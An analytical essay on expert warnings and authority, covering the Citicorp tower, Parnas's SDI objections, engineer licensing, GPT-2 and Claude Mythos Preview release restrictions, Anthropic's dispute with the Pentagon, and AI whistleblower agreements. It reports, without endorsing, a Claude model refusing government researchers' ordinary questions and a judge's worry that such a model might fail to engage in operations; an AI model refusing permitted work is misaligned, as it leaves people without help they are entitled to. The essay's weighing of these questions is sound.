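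Secrecy also kept other engineers from learning from the crisis. Kremer found that LeMessurier gave a conference paper on his 40 years in wind engineering in April 1995, just before the New Yorker article appeared. The paper discussed the Citicorp tower at length but left out the crisis. LeMessurier also told the MIT audience that he knew of a fifty-storey building that was likely to collapse, but declined to name it. This conduct is hard to reconcile with his reputation as a model of professional duty.

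### Was the tower really in danger?

For more than two decades after the New Yorker article appeared, nearly everyone who taught the case assumed that LeMessurier's calculations were right. Researchers at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, then tried to check them. *Wind Effects on a Tall Building with Square Cross-Section and Mid-Side Base* (Park, Duthinh and colleagues, 2019) calculated the load on each part of the structure at every instant, using pressures measured a thousand times a second at hundreds of points on a wind-tunnel model of similar proportions. In diagonal winds, the force tending to topple the building in the direction of the wind was about 20 per cent lower than in winds blowing straight at a face, and the braces were about a quarter less stressed.

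Their model put the tower on open ground, without the surrounding buildings. But Dat Duthinh, one of the researchers, later saw the original wind-tunnel results, which had included those buildings and also showed that face winds were worse. According to Duthinh in *Modern reassessment of the Citicorp building design wind loads*, LeMessurier seems to have gone wrong by treating a diagonal wind as two face winds, each pushing steadily at full strength, which doubles the load in some braces and cancels it in others. Real gusts do not peak on both faces at the same moment. Computers in 1978 could not follow all the loads through time, so engineers had to simplify.

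Duthinh points out that the current American standard requires engineers to apply only 75 per cent of each wind load when two act together. But if LeMessurier was right about which braces carry both loads, those braces would still carry one and a half times the load from wind on a single face. The argument that the bolts were safe therefore depends on NIST's more detailed calculation.

NIST's *Blown Away* concludes that the repair was unnecessary, provided that the tower was safely designed for head-on winds. But LeMessurier's staff had left out a safety factor, which would have weakened the joints in any wind. Park and colleagues did not have a complete set of drawings, so they chose their own sizes for the steel members and made sure they were strong enough. They compared wind directions and did not test the real bolts. In 1995 Robertson's office wrote to ENR, implying that the tower's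 problems had been worse than LeMessurier admitted. LeMessurier probably overestimated the effect of diagonal winds, but nobody has shown that the bolted tower was safe.

Robert McNamara, who managed the project in LeMessurier's firm, told Kremer that LeMessurier had studied diagonal winds at the start and decided that they did not govern the design. If so, NIST's work suggests that LeMessurier's original conclusion was correct.

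LeMessurier did well on three of the four questions about a builder's claim. His claim concerned a mechanism, he had a career's worth of feedback on ordinary buildings, and the claim went against his interests. He may still have been wrong. He did badly on the fourth question because outsiders could not check his claim. According to Engineers Ireland, he released neither his firm's internal report nor the wind-tunnel tests, even while he was lecturing on the lessons of the case. The writer whose book ENR reviewed eventually found the report among LeMessurier's papers at Harvard.

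He still had good reason to speak up. Suppose he had given his analysis only a one-in-ten chance of being right, and had assumed that a collapse would kill 2,000 people, 1 per cent of the Red Cross's upper estimate. Even with the damper working, the expected toll would have been 3.6 deaths a year. A repair costing about $8 million would have been worth making even on much weaker evidence than he had.

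### A duty to inform

NSPE's *Code of Ethics for Engineers* puts public safety, health and welfare first. If an engineer's judgment is overruled in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Engineers must keep their clients' secrets unless the law or the code requires them to speak. They must refuse to sign or seal plans that do not meet engineering standards, and if the client insists, they must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

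These are duties to tell people and to refuse to take part. The code does not authorise an engineer to stop anyone else's work, nor does it specify how far the engineer must pursue a concern. NSPE's ethics board said that there was no black-and-white standard for what engineers should do after they have pointed out a danger.

The power to stop work comes from the law. American states license engineers, and cities normally require a licensed engineer's seal on the drawings for a large building before they issue a permit. An engineer who refuses to seal the drawings can delay construction, at least until the client finds another engineer who will. City building departments can halt work or order a building vacated, state boards can take away a licence, and courts can award damages. LeMessurier could have refused his seal before construction, but by 1978 only Citicorp and the city could close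 the tower. The ethics board therefore had good reason to judge the city engineer in its example as severely as the designer.

In April 1978, three months before LeMessurier made his discovery, the US Supreme Court rejected a profession's attempt to override a market on its own authority. NSPE's code had prohibited engineers from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that competition would push engineers towards cheap and dangerous work. This was an argument from epistemic authority, and it had some merit, since the Citicorp tower used bolts to save money. The Court held that antitrust law does not let a private body decide that competition is bad for the public, and that such arguments should be made to Congress. NSPE had to remove the rule. But the ruling did not affect state registration boards, which had legal authority and could keep their rules, even those against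 competitive bidding.

### Why Parnas did not trust the software

Computer scientists had no professional seal that they could refuse to put on a design. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless, which became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". It would need software to detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys, aim the weapons and check what they had hit. In 1985 the Pentagon office in charge asked a panel of computer scientists to identify the problems they would have to solve first. One member, David Parnas, had done research in software engineering for more than 20 years, including eight working on software for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June and explained why in eight short essays, published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

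He began by explaining why software fails more often than other engineering products. In a bridge, a small change in load causes a small change in stress, so if the bridge holds at 10 tons and at 12, an engineer can be confident that it will hold at 11. Software lacks this continuity, and one changed input can make a program follow a path that nobody has tested. Testing every path is infeasible, because a program that depends on 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10^18 combinations. A computer that tested a billion every second would need more than 36 years.

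Programmers cope by trial and error. They test the software under realistic conditions, let people use it, and repair what goes wrong. Parnas remembered programmers flying out by helicopter to fix software on Navy ships, and repair notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. He opposed SDI because it ruled out every part of this process.

Nobody could test the missile defence system in a real nuclear war. Its designers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change both for the attack. The war might last only an hour or so, leaving no time to find and correct errors.

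Backups would not make the software reliable either. Parnas had seen software survive losing some of its parts only where designers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and independent, and the system had spare capacity and did not have to meet every deadline. An attacker would try to break all of these conditions at once. Assuming independent failures is also what made the two reactor pumps look much safer than they were.

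Parnas also considered whether better methods could replace experience. Mathematicians could prove some programs correct, but the ones he had seen were under 500 lines long. Researchers have since done this for much longer programs, such as the core of the seL4 operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of code when they proved it correct in 2009. Parnas's other objection to proofs has held up better. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough about a future attack to write a specification they could trust.

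Parnas claimed that nobody could ever have good reason to believe that the system would work, which is easier to defend than a claim to know that it would fail. He added that if he were given the job and all the resources he wanted, "I could not do it", and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

Parnas was well qualified to make this claim. It was mostly about how software behaves, and he had spent years learning how military programs go wrong. He also wrote so that non-programmers could follow the argument. He was giving up the $1,000 a day that the panel paid (Parnas, 1988, *SDI*). The New York Times (1985) reported that he remained a consultant to the Navy and had no general objection to developing weapons.

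### The replies

The rest of the panel carried on and reported as the Eastport Study Group. A covering memo on its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) quotes the panel's task, to devise "an appropriate computational/communications response" and recommend research to carry it out. That wording presupposes that such a response exists. The panel agreed that software was a central difficulty and criticised the Pentagon's contractors for designing the weapons before the software. But it thought the problem could be solved if designers gave up tight central control and let groups of weapons fight more or less independently. Each group's software could then be simpler and easier to test, and one failure would not bring down the rest.

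This is the best of the replies because it changes the design that Parnas was attacking. But the separate stations would probably run much the same software, so a new kind of decoy that fooled one would fool them all. Parnas also argued that the stations would still have to share information to tell decoys from warheads, so dividing up the system would not remove the complexity. Tests of a single station would have revealed many ordinary errors, but not how all the stations would behave in an attack nobody had seen.

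Others answered that SDI did not have to be perfect, because a defence that stopped some missiles might still discourage an attacker who could not be sure which would get through. The two sides partly had different goals in mind. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software*, Parnas (1986) argued that a country which could not trust its defence could not give up nuclear deterrence, and giving it up was the point of Reagan's proposal. If the goal was only to make an attack less certain to succeed, a defence of doubtful reliability might be worth something, but Parnas's knowledge of software could not settle how much, or whether it was worth the price.

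Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories compared SDI to the telephone network, which was huge and complicated but reliable. However, telephone engineers had built their network over decades of daily use and repaired it as they went, which Parnas said SDI's engineers could not do.

In a letter of 31 July, John McCarthy (1985), one of the founders of AI research, wrote that the critics were "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. It is fair to question any expert's competence and motives, and some of the critics did oppose the programme on political grounds. But the charge fitted Parnas poorly, since he worked for the military and had built this kind of software. An outsider could at least see that the field was divided, because *Statement on SDI* (1985), a paper from McCarthy's files, quotes a report in the journal Science on the controversy among computer scientists.

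Parnas told the Times that scientists and engineers had a duty to tell the President and the public that they had "no technological magic". He had done so, but that gave him no power to block the project, and Congress continued to fund SDI research. The Pentagon never built the full system, so nobody found out whether its software would have worked.

### How programmers came to be heard

Computer professionals had made similar arguments against missile defence before the SDI debate, with less effect. R&D World's *Who Speaks for Science?* reports a talk in which the historian Rebecca Slayton compared that debate with one in the late 1960s over plans for anti-ballistic missiles.

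In *Arguments That Count* (2013), Slayton asks why physicists dominated the earlier debate. They could calculate a radar's range or how a decoy would fall, and other people accepted their calculations as science. Programmers knew from experience that large systems fail when people first use them, but they had no recognised discipline to support this claim, so it sounded like anecdote. The phrase "software engineering" only became common after a NATO conference in 1968. By 1985 the field had textbooks, research methods and a literature on why large projects go wrong. According to her profile at the IT History Society, Slayton is interested in how this "scientific" way of talking about software changed the advice given to governments.

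If she is right, others may not notice when someone is better placed to know. The programmers of 1969 already had good reasons for their doubts, but a senator could not easily tell them from other opponents of the missiles. The new discipline made their knowledge easier to recognise. Experts still disagreed, as McCarthy's letter shows, and a field can acquire textbooks and journals without learning to predict anything.

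### Why most programmers need no licence

Anyone in the United States may write software for a living. In *Professional responsibilities of software engineers*, Parnas (1994) noted that people often entered the field without an engineering education or registration as an engineer, and he looked for ways to raise the field's standards. In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers.

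The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society of computing professionals, opposed licensing the following year. It argued that nobody yet knew how to guarantee that software was safe, so a licence would give the public false confidence. The general engineering exams also tested subjects that had little to do with programming. Parnas had made a similar complaint about the state of the art, but he supported licensing. Both positions make sense, because a licence can keep out people who lack the knowledge a profession has, even though it cannot certify knowledge the profession lacks.

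The states introduced a national exam for software engineers in 2013. Only 81 people had taken it when the exam council announced that it would be discontinued, and the last sitting was in April 2019. Few programmers had any reason to take it, because companies don't have to show a city official an engineer's seal before releasing an app, and state laws usually exempt engineers who work on their own company's products. Even the makers of cars and medical devices can therefore employ unlicensed engineers.

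Programmers do have codes of ethics. Loui and Miller (2007), in *Ethics and Professional Responsibility in Computing*, say these express obligations to clients, employers, other professionals and the public. Under ACM's current code, from 2018, members should avoid harm and report any signs of risk in a system. Members may need to "blow the whistle" if their leaders do nothing, though the code warns that careless reports can also do harm. The code also calls for extraordinary care in identifying the risks of machine learning systems.

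On paper this is much like the engineers' code, and the main difference is the penalty for ignoring it. ACM can expel a member, who may then go on working as before, while a state board can end a structural engineer's career. The difference also matters to someone who obeys, because a programmer who refuses to approve a release can be replaced the same afternoon by a colleague with no licence to lose. Whether the law protects that programmer from being fired is a separate question.

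### Licences for AI developers

Most proposals to license AI development apply to companies or their models. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license work on AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system that September. Their bill of September 2025 would instead prohibit companies from releasing an advanced system unless they took part in a federal evaluation programme.

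The legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma has proposed licensing AI engineers. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2024), she argues for required training, professional standards and malpractice suits, as in medicine.

The case for a company licence is that someone who does not profit from the release would decide whether to allow it. The licence could also work before any harm occurs, which matters if the harm might be larger than the company could pay for. A personal licence would give engineers something to lose if they approved a system they believed to be dangerous. If the law also required a licensed engineer's signature before release, an engineer's refusal to sign would make the system harder to release.

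Critics reply that licences protect established companies. Altman was asking for a rule that OpenAI could afford and a new competitor might not, so his support is weaker evidence than a warning that only cost him money. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing would not work, because training a given kind of model keeps getting cheaper, so a regulator would have to police more and more people. They also worried that licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few companies' models, and so exposed to the same faults. A developer in another country would not need an American licence.

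The ACM's old objection to personal licences may be the hardest to answer. A structural engineer's seal carries weight because other engineers can check the drawings against agreed standards for loads and materials, though if LeMessurier was right, even those standards failed to cover a problem at Citicorp. AI developers have no comparable standard for judging whether a system will reliably do what they intend. An engineer could honestly certify that the company had run certain tests and reported all the results, but certifying that the system is safe would require knowledge that nobody could examine them on.

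## AI developers who restricted their own models

AI developers own their models, so they can hold them back without a licence or a court order. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Anthropic also refused to let the US military use its Claude models for two purposes, and the government responded by trying to stop defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

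### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a research laboratory with no products for sale, announced GPT-2, a language model that could write paragraphs of coherent prose. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI wrote that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse and spam. It published a much smaller version instead and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure.

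According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI switched in May from withholding the full model to a "staged release", in which it would publish larger and larger versions and watch how people used them. The table lists each version's size in parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Share of the full model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | 8% |
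| May | 355 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 50% |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% |

In August OpenAI warned that it might change the plan if someone misused the half-size version or if one of its research partners found a problem. It released the full model in November, reporting "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. They admitted that they could not know of every threat, and that determined people could build such a model without OpenAI's help.

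Outsiders could test GPT-2's capabilities. Research partners with access to the full model found that its output could be as credible as New York Times articles and was very hard to detect, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, and OpenAI knew of five other groups that had built the full model themselves. But a claim about outcomes required predicting what spammers and propagandists would do with the model, and OpenAI's researchers had no record of predicting such people's behaviour.

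The lack of observed misuse is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, and a spammer who used GPT-2 had no reason to announce it. Suppose an outsider had thought in February that the full model had a chance p of causing serious misuse, and that somebody would notice any such misuse by November with probability d. If nobody notices anything, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

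p(1 − d) / (1 − p·d)

If p is 20 per cent and observers would notice misuse half the time, the chance falls to 11 per cent after nine months in which they notice none. If they would notice it only one time in ten, the chance falls only to 18 per cent, and the outsider has learned almost nothing.

The years after November 2019 were a better test, because anyone could download the full model. No major disinformation campaign is known to have been built on GPT-2, and people can now download far more capable text generators for free. If OpenAI meant that GPT-2 itself would do serious damage, it was probably wrong. But it was mostly warning that the model might, and insuring a house against a small risk of fire isn't a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. This defence would excuse almost any warning, though, so OpenAI can't count GPT-2 as a successful forecast either. The episode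 gave it little of the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good judgment requires.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of using fear to get publicity, and others thought GPT-2 was no more worrying than photo-editing software. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision to withhold the full model, arguing that fake media was easier to make than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth. OpenAI lost no sales from the delay because it had nothing to sell, though the delay annoyed researchers who wanted to reproduce the work. It also brought the model far more attention than a technical paper usually gets. For nine months, anyone who wanted the full model and could not build a copy had to accept OpenAI's judgment.

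### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software, but did not make it generally available. Anthropic reported that the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic had not built the model specifically for this. A model that can understand and change complicated software can also find its weak points, and knowing about them helps an attacker as much as the person who has to fix them.

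Anthropic expected other models to catch up with Mythos Preview before long, so it tried to give defenders a head start. Through Project Glasswing, it let a consortium that included Amazon Web Services use the model to find and fix flaws. Participants paid $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also briefed senior US officials before the announcement and later gave government partners access. It published a 244-page document on the model's abilities, the first time it had done so for a model it was not selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

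The claim about software flaws was a mechanism claim, and the people who maintain the software could check it by reproducing each flaw. Everyone else had to wait until the flaws were fixed, because publishing them earlier would help attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provided some independent evidence in April, when Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the institute's small, weakly defended test network. That result confirmed an advance in skill, but a well-defended company would be a harder target.

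In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted the restriction and noted that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. InfoQ (2026) describes a more skeptical Reddit discussion, in which people debated whether the announcement was hype or marketing and brought up GPT-2. One commenter thought the model might be useful for finding vulnerabilities, but said outsiders could not tell whether it was worth its price for anything else. This was a fair complaint about the restricted access, but it did not dispute the ability that Anthropic gave as its reason for the restriction.

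It is much harder to know what would have happened if Anthropic had put Mythos Preview on sale in April. The value of a head start depends on how quickly defenders use it. If software makers fix a fraction f of the remaining flaws every week, then after n weeks the share still open is

(1 − f)^n

Anthropic released a similar model to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement. If software makers fixed 5 per cent of the remaining flaws each week, 63 per cent would still have been open by then, compared with 13 per cent if they fixed 20 per cent a week. Anthropic knew better than anyone how many flaws its model could find, but the software makers were better placed to know how fast they could repair them. Customers also have to install the repairs.

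Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards good enough to selling a public version in less than three months. The June model, Fable 5, had safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Anthropic launched a separate model, Claude Mythos 5, for organisations that already had access to Mythos Preview, and planned to lift some of those safeguards for them. This is consistent with Anthropic's account that it needed time to build protections, but also with the danger having been smaller than Anthropic had suggested, or with commercial pressure having shortened the wait. Outsiders could distinguish between these explanations only by testing how well the new safeguards worked.

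Within eight months, other developers had caught up with the ability that Anthropic restricted in April 2026. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken through its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A single developer's restriction can delay the spread of an ability, but can't prevent it once rivals have the ability too.

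Anthropic's knowledge helped the organisations in Project Glasswing learn where their software was weak and decide what to repair first. Anthropic made the choice for everyone else, who could not buy the model at any price. It had every right to restrict its own product, but this meant that a private company was deciding who got help with their security first, and being good at training models does not make a company good at making that decision.

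### Warnings as advertisements

When a developer warns that its model is dangerously capable, it also tells customers that the model is capable. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that such warnings are marketing, and a developer cannot dispel that suspicion just by sounding sincere. But a warning can be good marketing and still be true. If software makers can reproduce the flaws that Anthropic's model finds, it hardly matters whether the company wanted publicity. The motive matters more for claims that nobody can check, such as a prediction of what criminals would do with the model.

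The cost of a restriction is also some evidence of whether the developer believes its own warning. A laboratory that only wanted attention could easily have afforded to hold back GPT-2. Holding back Mythos Preview cost more, because Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales. But it still charged the organisations it let in, and it gained influence with government agencies when it badly needed some. By mid-April, journalists were reporting that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, only weeks after the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

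### Two limits on military use

That order came out of a dispute over Claude's terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Claude's terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department did not regard these limits as a security risk at the time. It had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

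In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed epistemic authority over Claude but not authority over military decisions. In January he wrote to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and not from any wish to second-guess the department about military operations. In February he added publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

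Anthropic gave different kinds of arguments for the two limits. On weapons, it accepted that fully autonomous systems "may prove critical for our national defense", but argued that today's most advanced AI is not reliable enough to run them. It offered to work with the department to make these systems more reliable, but the department did not accept.

Tests could check much of this. The department and outside cloud companies evaluate each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. To show with 95 per cent confidence that Claude picks the wrong target less than once in 1,000 times, testers would need about 3,000 correct choices in a row. Computers can simulate that many targets quickly, so running enough tests is far easier than it was for nuclear reactors. Parnas's objection to missile defence software is a bigger obstacle,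 because an enemy will try to create situations that the testers did not think of.

Like "safe", the phrase "not reliable enough" includes a judgment about how many errors are tolerable. That number depends on how often human soldiers make the same mistake and how many lives would be lost with a slower weapon. The department has a better claim than Anthropic to make that judgment, and it answers to elected officials for it.

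Anthropic's case for the surveillance limit was also partly technical, since it argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But its main argument was moral. AI can combine location records, browsing history and other scattered data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and Amodei argued that the law did not yet account for this. The Free Press Journal reports that he acknowledged some of this surveillance may be legal but called it "incompatible with democratic values". Training Claude gave Anthropic's staff no special insight into what a democracy should allow its government to do, so they deserve no more deference on that point than other thoughtful citizens.

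But Anthropic did not need special insight to refuse. A printer can turn down a job without being an authority on politics, and under their professional code, engineers should refuse work they consider unsafe. It was harder to determine whether this customer could force Anthropic to comply.

### A supplier's veto

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that no supplier should be able to veto a lawful military decision. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had many other suppliers.

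The argument for this position is strong. Voters can't remove Anthropic's board the way they can remove a president who misuses a weapon. An army that buys from hundreds of companies would also find it hard to plan if each one set its own forbidden uses. Michael gave an example in a sworn statement. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Having to make that call could cause a dangerous delay if a missile were already in flight.

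But the limits gave Anthropic much less control than the word "veto" suggests. They existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter it or switch it off once it was running on military systems. It could keep Claude out of two uses but could not stop the military from carrying them out by other means, and it had offered to help the department move to another supplier. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department had said that it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore mainly about who would decide on such uses in future.

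Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. The department could instead have bought another model, as in an ordinary failed negotiation.

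Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk followed on 3 March. The government normally uses that label for companies with links to foreign adversaries, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing that "we are very close here".

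### Two courts, two answers

The department had used two separate laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged it in two courts.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Does a "supply chain risk" require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
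| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 covers an adversary secretly sabotaging military systems, and that openly insisting on a contract term was nothing like sabotage. The government had first argued that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. It later dropped this argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can inspect. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, mainly because the company had argued with it in public. Lin ruled that the Constitution does not let the government punish a company for arguing with it publicly, though the department was free to choose another supplier.

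The appeals court majority read the 2018 law more broadly. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, and MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's worry that a "critical defense system" relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

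Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority relied on two incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one government agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a possible military operation would break its terms. Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. In the first, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had raised a question with a contractor, and Amodei had told the department that Anthropic did not object.

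Lin's account makes the evidence look weak, but weak evidence can satisfy the test the appeals court applied. The court asked only whether the department's fear was reasonable, and it gave the government the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases because national security was at stake. The main disagreement is over what Congress meant by a supply chain risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress was worried about saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words pointed the other way.

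The hearing in May had shown how Anthropic's candour about its models could hurt it. Two of the judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI, together with the government's distrust of the company, was reason enough for the department to act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In November a think tank aligned with Trump made much the same argument to the court, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). Anthropic was arguing that Claude was too unreliable to choose targets by itself, and its opponents used that unreliability as a reason to keep Claude out of all military work.

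The two arguments are not equally good. A model can be accurate enough to summarise intelligence reports for an analyst who checks them, but not accurate enough to fire a missile unsupervised. Katsas instead feared that Anthropic would deliberately train Claude to refuse. When he asked why the limit on autonomous weapons could not be built into the model, Anthropic's lawyer answered that this was not currently possible, according to Courthouse News. That might change in a future version, but the department tests every new version before using it, and the lawyer argued that if it did not trust its own tests, it could decline to buy the new version.

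On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). For now the designation stands, so the department can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not stop the rest of the government from using Claude.

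### What the refusal cost, and whose choice it replaced

Michael's official memo accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for its own public relations. A reputation for standing up to the Pentagon may well appeal to some customers and to the engineers Anthropic wants to hire, but the dispute also threatened to cost the company a lot of money. Anthropic told the California court that if all the sanctions stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients tied to the department, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by several billion dollars. Anthropic had an incentive to make its losses sound large in court, but more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the sanctions, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

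Anthropic could also have avoided the consequences of refusing, which it had known since at least 24 February, by signing and saying nothing. Its warning on the weapons limit therefore passes the test of interest better than the warnings about GPT-2 or Mythos. This makes it more likely that Anthropic believed what it said about reliability, though only testing can show whether it was right.

OpenAI reached similar limits. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. In July OpenAI described the role of companies like itself as "to help inform those decisions, not make them alone". If the department accepted those terms, it is hard to see why it found Anthropic's two limits intolerable. The contracts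 may differ in how strictly they bind the department. Amodei, who is not a neutral judge of a competitor, dismissed OpenAI's protections as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Michael has also described Anthropic's terms as much broader than two limits, complaining on television in November that they prohibited battlefield management and weapons development.

Anthropic's emails and its offer of joint research gave the department information that it could use or ignore. The two limits went further by replacing the department's choice with Anthropic's, but only about Claude. Hegseth's directive of 27 February affected people who had no part in the dispute. A company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to give up either the army's business or Claude. Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to order this.

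Such a sanction could also make AI developers less willing to speak, especially those who, unlike Anthropic, could not afford to go to court over what they had said. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the sanction threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand how the technology could go catastrophically wrong.

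## The Right to Warn letter and whistleblower law

Anthropic could decide what to tell the public about Claude, but people who work at AI companies usually can't make that choice because they have signed confidentiality agreements. *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) says that a US company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it has led to something like a data breach, a loss to investors or harm to consumers. Until that happens, the public may depend on an employee to disclose the behaviour.

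### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. According to the report, quoted in Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk.

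Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. In a statement quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it. On 23 May OpenAI told former staff it would not cancel any vested equity, and released most of them from the non-disparagement promise, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

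A threat like this can work even if nobody carries it out. Someone with $2 million at stake who saw a 10 per cent chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 for speaking out, while nearly all the benefit of the warning would go to other people. Warnings are therefore likely to be too rare for the same reason that safety measures are. While the agreements were in force, former staff's silence was poor evidence that they had no concerns.

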